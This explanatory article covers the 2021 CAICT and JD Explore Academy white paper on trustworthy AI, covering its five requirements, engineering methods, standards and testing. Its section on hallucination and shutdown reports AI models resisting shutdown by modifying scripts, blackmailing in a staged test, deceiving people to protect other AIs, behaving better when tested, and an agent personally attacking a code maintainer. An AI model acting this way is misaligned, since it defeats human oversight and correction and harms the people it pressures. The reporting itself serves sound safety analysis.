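# The 2021 White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence by CAICT and JD Explore Academy

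## The white paper, its authors and its five requirements

The *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (可信人工智能白皮书, 2021) is a Chinese report on how to turn ethical principles for AI into engineering and management practice. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank and testing body under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), wrote it with JD Explore Academy, the research institute of the e-commerce company JD. The authors use "trustworthy AI" to mean both AI whose security, reliability, explainability and accountability justify people's trust in it and the methods for achieving this.

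By 2021, governments, companies and professional societies had issued dozens of lists of AI principles, most of which called for AI to be transparent and fair. Engineers could find much less guidance on how to build such a system. CAICT and JD Explore Academy treated the principles as largely agreed and asked what companies, industry bodies and the government would have to do to meet them.

### Authors, date and status

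CAICT released the white paper at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. Digital Policy Alert's *Published White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in a database of technology regulation, dates the release to 9 July 2021. More than 20 research institutions, companies and universities launched a joint initiative on trustworthy AI at the conference, according to Xinhua's *China's AI industry scale exceeds 40 bln USD in 2020* (2021). MacroPolo called the document China's first high-profile white paper on the subject in *Beijing's Approach to Trustworthy AI Isn't So Dissimilar from the World's* (2021). Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) finished an English translation on 25 August, according to its *Translation Snapshot Chinese AI White Papers* (2023).

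The white paper is advisory, and the OECD's database of national AI policies lists it as a non-binding report with MIIT as the responsible organization. That entry makes the paper look a little more official than it is, because the title page names both CAICT, which belongs to the ministry, and JD Explore Academy, which is part of a private company. He Wei (2021), in *More responsible, trustworthy technology called for*, a China Daily report from the conference, describes the academy as JD's in-house research unit and quotes its director, Tao Dacheng. Tao's first aim was to find ways to quantify how trustworthy an algorithm, model or system is, and that aim runs through the whole white paper.

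Much of the white paper's content first appeared in documents of the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), which is not one of the paper's authors. CAICT runs tests and industry pledges through the alliance. According to *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance* (Luong and Arnold, 2021), a group of institutions led by four state bodies, including MIIT, founded it in October 2017. Luong and Arnold counted 567 members on its published list, 511 of them companies, but state-owned enterprises and government members made up nearly half of the vice-chairs. Luong and Arnold think it reasonable to assume that the alliance follows the central government's priorities, possibly ahead of the industry's own. An AIIA pledge is therefore weak evidence of what Chinese companies would have chosen by themselves. At the conference in Shanghai, the alliance also set up a committee on AI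 governance and trustworthiness, with standards and evaluation among its tasks.

### The five risks

The white paper opens with five reasons why people might distrust AI, and it illustrates four of them with a case:

- Algorithms can be unsafe. A self-driving Uber car failed to recognize a pedestrian in time and killed her.
- Models can be opaque. In Texas, software scored schoolteachers on their teaching but could not give grounds for the scores they disputed.
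- Biased data can produce biased decisions. The case is COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend.
- Liability can be unclear when an automated system does harm, since the owner and the developer might each blame the other. The authors discuss this risk in general terms.
- Companies can misuse personal data. ZAO, a Chinese face-swapping app, collected users' facial data through the terms of its user agreement.

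The white paper mistakenly places its COMPAS example in Chicago. The well-known evidence comes from Broward County, Florida, where the news organization ProPublica obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in 2013 and 2014 and checked who later faced new charges. Privacy International's *ProPublica analysis finds bias in COMPAS criminal justice risk scoring system* gives the main results. Of the people the program predicted would reoffend, 61% were arrested again within two years. Only 20% of those it predicted would commit violent crimes did so. The program was wrong about equally often for black and white defendants, but it falsely marked black defendants as likely reoffenders at twice the rate of white defendants, and it more often wrongly rated white defendants as low risk.

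Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, disputed the analysis, partly because "biased" can mean several things. A program with equal overall error rates passes one test of fairness but can fail another based only on false alarms. Naming the wrong city doesn't weaken the white paper's general point, but it suggests that the authors used these cases as familiar illustrations without going back to the original studies.

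### Where the ideas came from

The authors trace the Chinese idea of trustworthy AI to the computer scientist He Jifeng, who proposed it in 2017. Their preface also cites Xi Jinping, who told a Politburo study session in October 2018 that China must ensure the "security, reliability, and controllability" of AI. Two of those three words became the name of the white paper's first requirement. The preface also cites the G20's June 2019 principles, which call for AI to be people-centered and trustworthy.

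JD already had its own list of six dimensions from 2019, which Zhou (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, gave as fairness, accountability, value alignment, robustness, reproducibility and explainability. Bowen Zhou, then president of JD's cloud and AI business, wrote that the international community had already reached a consensus on these six. The white paper also appeals to a global consensus, but it adds privacy and does not use value alignment or reproducibility as headings. A technical review that Zhou co-wrote, also called *Trustworthy AI*, has eight aspects. There was broad agreement on the general direction, but much less on the boundaries between principles.

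The closest precedent for the white paper's five requirements is the AIIA's draft *Joint Pledge on Artificial Intelligence Industry Self-Discipline*. The alliance released it on 31 May 2019 and took comments until 30 June, according to New America's *Translation* (2019). The full English text, in DigiChina's *Translation* (2019), has a chapter of five principles: AI should be secure and controllable, be transparent and explainable, protect privacy, clarify responsibilities, and be diverse and inclusive. The white paper's five requirements differ from these only in wording. In 2020 the alliance followed the pledge with operating guidelines for trustworthy AI.

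### The count of 84 documents

CAICT relies on a survey by three ETH Zurich researchers to show that the white paper's requirements reflect a worldwide consensus. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) recorded the principles in 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI. Five themes appeared in more than half of the documents, and each has a counterpart in the white paper.

| Theme in the survey | Documents, out of 84 | Requirement in the white paper |
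|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | Transparency and explainability |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | Diversity and inclusiveness |
| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | 60 | Reliability and controllability |
| Responsibility | 60 | Clear responsibilities |
| Privacy | 47 | Data protection |
| Beneficence (doing good) | 41 | None |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | None |

These figures are based on reading and judgment, not a word count. One researcher read the documents and attached 3,457 short labels to passages; 1,180 of the labels concerned ethical principles. Two researchers then sorted the labels into eleven broader themes. The figure for each theme is the number of documents that mention it, so a passing mention counts as much as a chapter.

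The figures support the claim that organizations that publish AI guidelines tend to raise the same few subjects, but they do not show that these subjects matter most. The Zurich researchers chose "more than half" as the cutoff, and beneficence missed it by two documents. The order also depends on how broadly they defined each theme. "Justice and fairness" includes bias, equality, accessibility, redress and much else, while "trust" includes only the word itself and appears in 28 documents, a third of the guidelines in the survey on which the white paper relies.

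Of the 84 documents in the survey, 34 came from the United States and Britain. Jobin and colleagues included only texts in English, German, French, Italian and Greek, and their table of issuers lists no Chinese organization. The Beijing AI Principles, which Chinese institutes and companies published in 2019, came out too late for inclusion, as RealKM's *Global convergence emerges around five ethical principles for AI* points out. The survey therefore gives CAICT poor evidence of a global consensus, but quite good evidence that the Chinese requirements resemble what Western organizations were asking for.

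Guidelines that share a principle can also disagree about what it requires. For transparency, data protection offices and non-profits mostly proposed audits, while companies preferred technical solutions. Few guidelines defined responsibility, and they differed widely on who was responsible. Some principles also conflict. Larger and more varied datasets may reduce bias, for example, but people who control their own data may not want to share it. Jobin and colleagues found no agreement on how to settle such conflicts, and they concluded that the field should move from writing principles to putting them into practice. The white paper takes up that advice. *Worldwide AI Ethics* (2022), a later review of 200 documents, still found most of them non-binding and vague about practical application.

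The dates make it unlikely that the five requirements came from the survey. AIIA published its draft pledge in May 2019, and the Zurich preprint appeared in June. CAICT seems to have had its headings already and then found credible support for them in the survey.

The pledge also offers a better clue to why these five requirements were chosen. A chapter of general provisions, placed before its five principles, asks developers to respect human freedom and dignity, improve well-being, be fair and avoid harm. Freedom and well-being correspond to the themes just below the survey's cutoff, and neither became a requirement in the white paper. A later article of the pledge calls for making ethical principles more measurable, and names four of the five as examples. It is much easier to test whether a system resists tampering or leaks data than whether it serves human dignity. So the five were probably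 chosen as much because CAICT, a testing body, could hope to check them as because there was international agreement on them, though the authors do not say this.

### What each requirement means

The definitions in AIIA's pledge are the clearest guide to the five headings.

*Reliability and controllability* covers the whole life of a system. Its developers should assess the risks, make it robust and hard to tamper with, and ensure that people can supervise it and take over quickly. The requirement is narrower than the survey's "non-maleficence", which also included psychological harm and long-term damage to society.

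*Transparency and explainability* requires that people be able to describe, monitor and reproduce how a system reaches its decisions, and trace a result back to its causes. The pledge extends this requirement to the developers' intentions, so publishing the code would not be enough.

*Data protection* corresponds to the pledge's article on privacy. Under that article, companies should collect personal information lawfully and only where they need it, protect it from leaks, and take special care with minors and similar groups.

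*Clear responsibilities* means settling the rights and duties of everyone involved, from research to operation, so that the responsible party can be identified quickly when harm occurs. The pledge already suggests insurance as a way to spread the cost, and the white paper returns to this idea.

The requirement of *diversity and inclusiveness* ("diversity and tolerance" in CSET's translation) covers fairness. The pledge calls for varied development teams, comprehensive training data and repeated tests, so that algorithms do not discriminate by race, gender, nationality, age or religious belief. Its definition does not include a right to challenge a decision or seek redress, both of which the Zurich researchers had counted under justice.

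### The framework, and why summaries of it differ

The white paper arranges its material in four levels. The top level is the five requirements, which state what a system should be like. The second is supporting technology, the technical methods that help a system meet those requirements. The third is company practice, which covers planning, design, development, testing and operation, as well as company culture and management. The fourth is industry practice, which consists mainly of shared standards and assessments. *Trustworthy AI framework and best practices* (Wang, 2023), a set of slides by CAICT's Wang Yuntao, uses the same four levels, with laws and ethical norms alongside them.

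The levels are meant to break a principle down until someone can act on it. "Clear responsibilities", for instance, becomes a better system log and a compensation scheme. However, the levels do not match up perfectly. The main supporting technologies serve stability (the white paper's word for resistance to attacks on a system's data or model, usually called robustness in English-language research), explainability, privacy and fairness, but not responsibility, which depends almost entirely on management and law.

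This mismatch helps to explain why the paper contains several lists, which can be confusing. The preface lists three core issues: stability, explainability and fairness. The definition of trustworthy AI includes four qualities: security, reliability, explainability and accountability. At the conference in Shanghai, Tao used a different set of four, which matches the technologies: stability, explainability, privacy protection and fairness. Wang later presented Tao's list as "four rulers" for judging whether a system is trustworthy.

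Only explainability appears on all of these lists. Privacy is missing from both the preface's core issues and the definition, and fairness is missing from the definition. A short summary of the white paper can therefore leave out privacy or fairness and still match a passage in it. The five requirements are the fullest list and the one the framework uses to organize companies' work.

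## How a company is told to build and run a trustworthy system

CAICT and JD give companies a procedure that covers a system from its first plans to daily use. Each stage should produce something another person can inspect, such as a list of requirements, a training record or a log. The technical methods for stability, explainability, privacy and fairness apply mostly during development.

### The team and the design stage

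The white paper advises a company to first set up a team that is responsible for trustworthy AI and answers to the head of the company. The team's rank matters because an engineer who finds a fault can rarely delay a product launch alone. In January 2026, CAICT's report on AI safety governance, *人工智能安全治理研究报告*, still found that in large companies one business department is usually responsible for AI safety and struggles to coordinate the others.

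At the design stage, the team draws up design requirements, which experts review. A bank that wants a model to decide on loan applications might list which data the bank may use, who can overrule the model, and how large a difference between groups of applicants the bank will accept. It is much easier to settle these points before training the model than afterwards.

Wang's slides contain a chart of the measures that belong to each requirement, along with the tests that should check them:

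| Requirement | Measures inside the company | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability and controllability | Design for human takeover, protection against attacks, monitoring in operation | Security and robustness |
| Transparency and explainability | Explanations of the algorithm, its functions and its purpose; a label showing that AI is in use | Reproducibility |
| Data protection | Data risk assessment, data governance, differential privacy, security monitoring | Compliance review |
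| Clear responsibilities | Fuller logs, defined rights and duties for users, compensation | Traceability |
| Diversity and inclusiveness | Fairness design, comprehensive data samples, feedback channels | Fairness |

Most of these measures are matters of design and management. Differential privacy is the only specific mathematical technique among them.

### Defending the model against attack

Attackers can poison an AI system's training data, for instance by planting examples that make the model respond wrongly to a secret trigger. They can also alter the inputs to a trained model. Wang's slides mention a report that the company RealAI unlocked 19 mobile phones with specially patterned glasses that fooled their face recognition.

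An input altered in this way is an adversarial example. The white paper describes its techniques in words and gives no formulas, but a standard way to make an adversarial example is the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original input, y is its correct label, θ stands for the model's parameters, and L is the loss, which measures how wrong the model's answer is. The gradient ∇ₓL shows how the loss would change if each input value changed slightly. The attacker keeps only the sign of each gradient entry and moves every input value up or down by the same small amount, ε, in the direction that increases the loss.

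Many tiny changes can add up to a large one. Suppose a simple model multiplies 10,000 pixel values by weights that average 0.1 in size and adds up the results. Moving each pixel by 0.01, up or down so that every change pushes the total the same way, shifts the total by 10,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10. That may well be enough to change the answer, even though the picture would look the same to a person.

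In adversarial training, developers make such examples, label them correctly and train the model on them. CAICT and JD admit that new attacks keep defeating old defences. *Trustworthy AI: From Principles to Practices*, a review for engineers by Zhou and seven colleagues at JD, describes how researchers fooled models that had gone through conventional adversarial training and proposed a stronger form of the training, which later attacks also defeated. Adversarial training also tends to lower a model's overall accuracy.

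Some researchers try to prove that no change to an input below a certain size can alter the model's answer. The exact calculation is too demanding for large networks, so they rely on approximations, and most of this work covers only inputs close to the training data. A company that reports a good robustness score should therefore say which attacks it tried and when.

### Explanations, and records in their place

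LIME is a method for explaining a single decision by a model too complex to read directly. If the bank's model rejects an applicant, LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the application and has the model score each one. It then fits a simple linear formula to the scores, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The formula might show that existing debt counted most heavily against this applicant. The formula holds only for applications very similar to this one, so it does not describe the bank's lending policy as a whole.

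Grad-CAM does a similar job for image recognition. An image network builds internal maps of where it has detected features. Grad-CAM uses gradients to calculate how strongly each map affects the score for an answer such as "pedestrian", then combines the maps into a heat map of the regions that raised the score. An engineer can use the heat map to see whether the network responded to the person or to the crossing behind them.

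These explanations can be unreliable. Zhou and colleagues point out that small changes in the input can greatly alter an explanation, and that it is hard to judge whether an explanation reflects what the model did. CAICT and JD also concede that explainability lags behind the rest of the technology, so they ask developers to keep records of the data and the training so that someone else can at least reproduce the system's behaviour.

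Record-keeping is a sensible stopgap, but an applicant whom the model rejects twice for the same reason still doesn't know what that reason is. Record-keeping also works best when one company builds the whole system. Large pre-trained models are costly and difficult for outsiders to reproduce, as Zhou and colleagues note, and most companies that adapt one cannot audit how its developer made it.

### Training on private data

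Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can affect a published result. Its usual definition, which the white paper does not give, is an inequality:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

M is a calculation that includes random noise, D and D′ are any two datasets that differ in one person's record, and S is any set of possible results. The ε here measures the loss of privacy and is unrelated to the ε in the attack formula. If ε is 0.1, e^ε is about 1.11, so adding or removing one person can make a result at most about 11% more likely. An observer can therefore learn very little about whether that person was in the data.

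Differential privacy makes published figures less accurate. With ε set to 0.1, the bank could add random noise with an average size of 10 to its count of borrowers who defaulted. This hardly matters for a count of 2,000, but it makes a count of 15 almost useless. The noise distorts counts for small groups the most, and these are often the groups whose treatment a fairness test needs to measure.

Federated learning lets several organizations train a model together without pooling their data. When banks with the same kinds of data about different customers use it, a central server sends each bank the current model. Each bank trains the model on its own customers' data and sends back only the parameter changes, which the server combines before starting another round. Another version is for organizations that hold different data about the same people, such as a bank and a shop.

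CAICT and JD acknowledge that federated learning can still leak data. For example, if a bank trains a linear model on a single record, the update is that record's values multiplied by the model's error, so whoever receives the update can nearly read off the record. Larger batches and more complex models make this harder but don't rule it out. The banks can add noise to their updates or use cryptography to hide each one from the server, but cryptography requires much more computing and communication.

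CSET's summary of the white paper presents federated learning and differential privacy as ways to withstand cyberattacks. Both techniques mainly protect personal data, though researchers have also used differential privacy to defend against adversarial examples. Neither would stop someone from breaking into a bank's computers.

### Fairness in a lending decision

Developers can correct unfairness before, during, and after training. Before training, they can collect more data on a neglected group, give its examples more weight, or remove information about group membership. Removal often fails because other details, such as an address, can reveal group membership. During training, they can penalize the model for differences between groups as well as for errors. After training, they can adjust the model's outputs, for example by changing the score an applicant needs.

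All these corrections require a measure of fairness. Under individual fairness, similar people should get the same answer, such as two applicants with the same income and debts. Group fairness compares totals between groups, and there are several ways to do so. Suppose the bank receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups and knows which applicants are qualified, meaning they would repay.

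| | Group A | Group B before correction | Group B after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 500 | 400 | 400 |
| Approved applicants | 600 | 420 | 480 |
| Approval rate | 60% | 42% | 48% |
| Qualified applicants approved | 450 (90%) | 300 (75%) | 360 (90%) |
| Unqualified applicants approved | 150 (30%) | 120 (20%) | 120 (20%) |

Before the correction, the two groups' approval rates differ by 18 percentage points overall and by 15 among qualified applicants. The bank then approves 60 more of group B's qualified applicants and leaves its other 120 approvals unchanged. Qualified applicants in both groups now have the same chance of approval, but the overall approval rates still differ by 12 points.

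To equalize the overall approval rates as well, the bank would have to approve another 120 people in group B. Only 40 qualified applicants remain in that group, so at least 80 of the new loans would go to people who would not repay. Approving all 40 would also create a 10-point gap in approval rates among qualified applicants, this time in group B's favour. The two goals conflict because half of group A is qualified but only 40% of group B is.

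CAICT and JD therefore tell companies to choose a fairness measure according to the system's use. A lender that wants to avoid turning away good borrowers would compare approval rates among qualified applicants from different groups. A government distributing a benefit among communities might care more about the overall share of each community that receives it. The choice is partly political, so it belongs in the requirements at the design stage, where people other than programmers can debate it.

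Real banks learn whether people repay only by lending to them, so they have no repayment record for applicants they wrongly refused. An equal score among the "qualified" can hide those past refusals. According to CAICT's 2026 report, Chinese financial institutions commonly adjust the weights of a model's features to balance its treatment of different groups. The report does not specify which measure of fairness they use or how much the gaps have shrunk.

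CAICT and JD accept that their requirements can conflict. Zhou and colleagues give several examples: training a model to resist attacks can make it less fair, a detailed explanation can expose private data, and publishing how an algorithm works can help people attack it. They suggest giving users, operators and auditors different amounts of information. Neither document has a general rule for deciding which requirement should give way.

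### Audits, human takeover and operation

Responsibility has no technique of its own, so it depends on audits and logs. Suppose the bank wrongly refuses a loan. A good log would show which version of the model made the decision, what data it received and whether an employee approved the result. Staff or outsiders can then check the log against the design requirements, though who pays still depends on a contract or a court ruling. Zhou and colleagues think internal auditors can examine the whole process without exposing trade secrets, while independent auditors do more to win public trust.

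CAICT and JD ask for a "one-button shutdown" so that people can take over from the system. At the bank, this button would immediately stop automatic decisions and send applications to loan officers. It would be of little use if the bank had dismissed its loan officers, so the bank also has to plan for the work that follows a shutdown.

Once the system is running, the company should tell users about it, keep monitoring it and have a way to compensate people it harms. Monitoring is necessary because a model that passed its tests may get worse as conditions change. For example, if the bank's model learned from years of low unemployment, it might misjudge applicants in a recession.

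In 2023 Wang applied the framework to recommendation algorithms, which choose the products or videos that an app shows to each user. He aimed to break the "information cocoon", in which people see only more of what they already like. Before launch, a company should classify the algorithm by risk, assess its impact and have its ethics reviewed. Once the algorithm is in use, the company should respect users' right to know and to decide, offer channels for complaints, and log user behaviour and recommendations so that reviewers can examine them later.

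Wang's slides also cover the algorithm itself. Users should be able to report recommendations they dislike and then see fewer of that kind. Few people send such reports, so the system also treats items that a user saw recently and did not click as a sign of disinterest. It adds seasonal goods and products from related categories to widen the selection.

These measures are much more concrete than the general framework, but they also show how its requirements can conflict. To offer more variety, the system needs a detailed record of each person's behaviour, which is hard to reconcile with data protection. A user who doesn't click an item may also just be busy. Wang gives no results showing that the measures made recommendations more varied, and a shop would take several of them anyway to sell more.

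### Hallucination and shutdown in later systems

The 2021 categories are still in use. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026), a review of medical AI, divides the subject into robustness, explainability, fairness, privacy and accountability. But the white paper came out before ChatGPT, and language models have since developed faults that its techniques were not designed to fix.

One is hallucination, in which a model produces false statements that sound plausible. Shi Lin of CAICT explains the cause in Ma Jun's *环球时报研究院邀请多位专家聚焦讨论:人工智能幻觉,怎么破?*, a Global Times report on a panel of experts. A language model builds its answer by repeatedly choosing a likely next word. If it chooses a wrong one, it may not detect the mistake, and the following words build on it. This can happen without an attacker, so a bank's chatbot that withstands every adversarial example could still give a customer false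 loan terms.

CAICT's 2026 report puts the hallucination rate above 10% for language models and above 30% for models that also handle images or other media. The figures come from CAICT's own tests, but the report does not name the models, describe the questions or explain the scoring, so they are best read as a sign that CAICT considers the problem serious.

Other tests also indicate that hallucination is a serious problem, but their figures differ. 港大經管學院 (2025), the University of Hong Kong's business school, tested 37 Chinese and American models in Chinese. GPT-5 did best, and ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro was the best Chinese model, some way behind GPT-5. Stanford's AI Index for 2026 reports rates of 22% to 94% in specialized fields, according to 紫牛新闻's *大模型出现幻觉怎么办？* (2026), a news report about a security company's products. Rates depend heavily on how hard the questions are, so the higher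 rates are not evidence that models got worse. All of these figures predate the strongest models of late 2026.

CAICT now tests for hallucination by comparing a model's answers with reliable sources and checking that they fit the user's question and the earlier conversation. Sina's *AI Safety Benchmark大模型迎合谄媚风险测试2026 Q3版结果发布* (2026) reported that CAICT also released results in November 2026 from a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A company following the 2021 procedure can easily add both tests to its list of requirements, but the white paper's four groups of techniques are less help once a model fails either test.

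The shutdown button has proved harder to guarantee than it seemed in 2021. CAICT's 2026 report says that OpenAI's o3 refused to shut down in 7 of 100 tests, a finding it credits to Palisade Research. The models avoided shutdown by modifying scripts, according to the OECD's *OpenAI o3 Model Defies Shutdown Commands and Exposes Linux Kernel Vulnerability* (2025). TechRepublic's *These AI Models From OpenAI Defy Shutdown Commands, Sabotage Scripts* adds that codex-mini did so 12 times and o4-mini once, while models from Anthropic, Google and xAI always complied when told to allow the shutdown. CAICT says all three OpenAI models showed a marked tendency to resist, which overstates the result for o4-mini.

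CAICT, citing the trade publication Campus Technology, also reports that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 84% of runs of a test in which it faced shutdown. The test was staged, so the figure is weak evidence of how often a model would do this in ordinary use.

The problem persists in newer models. According to the OECD's *Frontier AI Models Exhibit Peer-Preservation, Defy Shutdown Orders* (2026), researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz found that models including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro deceived people, without being told to, in order to stop other AI systems from being shut down. The OECD entry is an AI-generated summary and doesn't give rates. The experiment also differs from Palisade's, so the two results can't be compared to determine whether resistance is becoming more common.

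The practical lesson for a company following the white paper is to keep the stop button out of the system's reach. The models in Palisade's tests could interfere with their own shutdown because they had access to the script that would stop them. A bank could instead use a separate computer to cut off the model's access to customer accounts, which would work whatever the model did.

CAICT's 2026 report cites research in which large reasoning models, and agents with a memory, behaved more safely during tests than at other times. An audit based on such tests before launch would overstate the system's safety, so the white paper's advice to keep monitoring a system in operation is more important now than it was in 2021.

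Anthropic (2026) describes a real-world case in which an autonomous AI agent submitted a code change to matplotlib, a widely used charting library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind. A shutdown button could have prevented this only if someone had been watching the agent closely enough to press it.

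## Standards, outside testing, insurance and law: what the paper asked for and what followed

CAICT and JD thought companies needed outside help to earn public trust. They asked industry bodies to agree on standards, outside testers to check systems against those standards, and insurers to cover the losses when a system failed anyway. Insurers would need the test results, so their part depended on the standards and testing being in place. CAICT and JD also wanted the government to legislate faster, with pilots and sandboxes where regulators could try out rules on a small scale.

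### Standards

A standard lets outsiders check whether a system follows a principle. In the lending example, the bank's corrected model could count as fair or unfair, depending on the measure. A standard would specify which measure applies and how large a gap between groups is acceptable.

The national plan for such standards is the *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024), which MIIT wrote with the internet regulator, the economic planning agency and the standards administration. The guidelines divide AI standards into seven parts, the last being safety and governance. The governance standards should cover robustness, reliability, traceability, fairness, explainability and ethics reviews. These topics correspond to four of the white paper's five requirements. The fifth, data protection, fits under the neighbouring heading of safety and security.

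In their guidelines, MIIT and its co-authors aimed for more than 50 new national and industry standards by 2026, and for Chinese participation in at least 20 international ones. But governance is only one of the 50 topics the guidelines name, which range from smart chips to logistics, so the ministries could reach their target with one new standard on governance or none. CAICT's January 2026 report gives no count of the standards issued so far.

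The white paper may have influenced these guidelines. CAICT belongs to the ministry listed first among their authors, and it had promoted much the same principles for three years. However, the guidelines cite other documents as their basis, including China's Global AI Governance Initiative, and they never mention the white paper or use the phrase "trustworthy AI". They also contain none of its less common ideas, such as the reproducibility tests in Wang's chart, which would be better evidence of borrowing than a common word like "fairness".

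The shared wording could easily have come from elsewhere. CAICT's *Artificial Intelligence White Paper* (2022), a broader survey of the field, says that ISO/IEC, IEEE and China's own AI standards subcommittee, SC 42, were the first to work on general standards for trustworthy AI, from 2017 onwards. SC 42 has had a separate working group on trustworthiness since August 2020. According to the *Brief introduction to the Trustworthiness Research Working Group* from SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, the group's leaders were a researcher from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and three deputies from technology companies, none of them from CAICT. The group was preparing its own white paper on standards for trustworthy AI. Its earlier work included a 2018 standard for assessing deep-learning algorithms and a 2019 standard for testing machine-learning models.

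The Standardization Administration of China had already issued a national plan, the *Guidelines for the Construction of a National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Standards* (2020). CESI (2021), an electronics standards institute, published its own white paper on AI standards less than two weeks after CAICT and JD released theirs. The CAICT and JD paper could plausibly have influenced the 2024 guidelines through MIIT, but where those guidelines repeat ideas that ISO/IEC or SC 42 had already taken up, nothing shows that the paper was their source.

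In July 2025 MIIT/TC1, the ministry's technical committee for AI standards, published a guide to safety-governance standards for the sectors MIIT oversees. CAICT mentions the guide in one sentence of its January 2026 report and does not describe its own role in the committee. It also reports leading work on an industry standard for managing AI risk, which would set requirements for a company's organization, procedures and controls throughout a system's life. These requirements are close to what the white paper asked of companies in 2021.

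### Tests and certificates

Outside testing, like the work on standards, began before the white paper. In 2020 AIIA published the results of its first trustworthiness evaluation of commercial AI systems, covering 16 systems from 11 companies. CAICT later called the results an important reference for buyers. So when CAICT and JD recommended third-party evaluation in 2021, they were asking the industry to support work that CAICT and AIIA had already started.

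CAICT next set up an industry group for face recognition, the Trusted Face Application Protection Plan, to write standards and carry out tests, according to Biometric Update's *Telpo joins Chinese facial recognition best practices group*. Sheehan (2022) reports in *China’s New AI Governance Initiatives Shouldn’t Be Ignored* that CAICT and AIIA issued their first trustworthy AI certificates for face recognition systems in November 2021. In March 2022, CAICT began assessing how mobile apps handle facial data, according to Trivium China's *Watching the face watchers* (2022).

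App developers choose whether to apply for this last assessment. Voluntary testing tends to attract companies that expect to pass, so even accurate results can make the market look better than it is. The developer of an app like ZAO would have had little reason to apply.

CAICT's tests also broadened from trustworthiness to general quality. At the 2022 World AI Conference, CAICT's chief engineer announced a "Trustworthy AI" evaluation system that covers product capability, application maturity and risk control, according to BestHub's *How the World AI Conference Shaped the Future of Trustworthy AI*. Of these, only risk control clearly matches the white paper's concerns.

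The change is clearer in the evaluation that CAICT launched in January 2025 for multimodal models, which handle text, images and other media together. SenseTime, the first company to earn the top grade, 4+, described the test in an announcement titled *A First in China*. More than 60 organizations wrote the standard, and the test has four modules (core capabilities, comprehension, generation and specialized testing) with more than 30 indicators. SenseTime says its model did well at combining and converting different media and was adaptable and easy to use. The announcement does not mention fairness, privacy, explainability or resistance to attack. A buyer who took "Trusted AI" in the test's name to mean that CAICT had checked these qualities could be misled.

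A certificate of this kind means that CAICT tested one version of a system and found that it reached a certain level of one standard. It doesn't cover the next version or how a customer will use the system. Failure rates would also help, but little information about them is available. SenseTime gives its grade but no scores. CAICT's 2022 account of the AIIA evaluation gives the number of systems but no failure rates, and the hallucination rates CAICT gave later are for unnamed models.

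CAICT is a third party in that it neither builds nor buys the systems it tests. It is less independent of the industry and the state, because it belongs to a ministry that promotes AI, runs tests through an alliance made up mostly of companies, and writes its standards with help from organizations across the industry. Companies know where their systems fail, which is a good reason to involve them, but they also have an interest in a test they can pass. Published failure rates would let outsiders judge whether the test was too easy. Sheehan saw a risk that certification would become bureaucratic rent-seeking.

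### The benchmark and the commitments

CAICT's main safety test for language models and similar systems is the AI Safety Benchmark, which it started through AIIA with more than 30 organizations. In its January 2026 report, CAICT says the benchmark has more than a million test items and more than 20 attack methods. The items cover more than 30 types of risk across legal and political red lines, data security, and social ethics. A 2025 revision regrouped the tests under content, protection, application, scenarios and frontier risks. The benchmark also includes the sycophancy test whose results came out in November 2026.

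A million items are enough for precise measurement. Spread evenly over 30 types of risk and 20 attacks, they would give about 1,700 items for each combination. If a model failed 5% of these, the margin of error would be about one percentage point. The benchmark's set for models that write computer code has only about 15,000 items for 9 programming languages, 14 functions and 13 attacks, or about nine for each combination. One more failure would change the result for a combination by 11 points. The set is still large enough to compare languages, with about 1,700 items for each, and attacks, with about 1,150 for each, but it's too small to show reliably which combination causes the most trouble.

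Four and a half years after the white paper, CAICT had built a large test of its own, but the industry had not agreed on a common one. A large sample makes a score more precise, but the test questions may have little in common with those a bank's customers ask, and testers may disagree about which answers are unsafe. CAICT admits that China has no authoritative, unified system for testing AI safety. Testing bodies use different methods, data and measures, so their results are hard to compare, and specialized tests for fields such as finance and medicine cover few situations. CAICT cites Stanford's AI Index for a similar lack of agreement internationally.

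In December 2024, CAICT and AIIA also published the AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary pledge for companies. By July 2025, 18 companies had disclosed their work in six areas: risk management, model security, data security, infrastructure security, transparency and frontier safety research. The disclosures describe 43 typical practices, including how companies organize their safety teams, carry out adversarial tests and respond to emergencies. By January 2026, CAICT counted 22 signatories to the pledge.

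These disclosures give outsiders something specific to ask about, unlike most lists of principles, but they are still the companies' own accounts. CAICT suggests that the industry could in future use sandbox tests and third parties to make sure that the disclosures are true and the measures work, which implies that such checks were not yet routine.

The white paper's influence is best documented in CAICT's own later work. The preface to the January 2026 report lists the 2021 paper first among four earlier CAICT publications it builds on. In 2022, CAICT reused the paper's framework and called trustworthy AI a bridge between governance and industrial practice. BestHub reports that JD's research institute and CAICT's East China branch opened a joint laboratory at the 2022 conference, so JD remained involved for a time. A year later, according to BestHub, CAICT released another white paper on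 trusted AI, this time with Tsinghua University and Ant Group.

In the 2026 report, CAICT arranges a company's work by management and technology, and by whether the company develops, deploys or uses a model. The five requirements are no longer the main headings. CAICT kept only the step-by-step procedure for companies and the demand for shared tests, the parts closest to its own business.

CAICT and JD also advised caution in research on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. The commitments address this to a small extent under their heading on frontier safety. In its 2026 report, CAICT says AI that exceeds human intelligence is far off and warns that nobody can be sure it would share human interests. It calls for international cooperation and research on building safety in from the start, but proposes no limits on research into such AI.

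### Insurance

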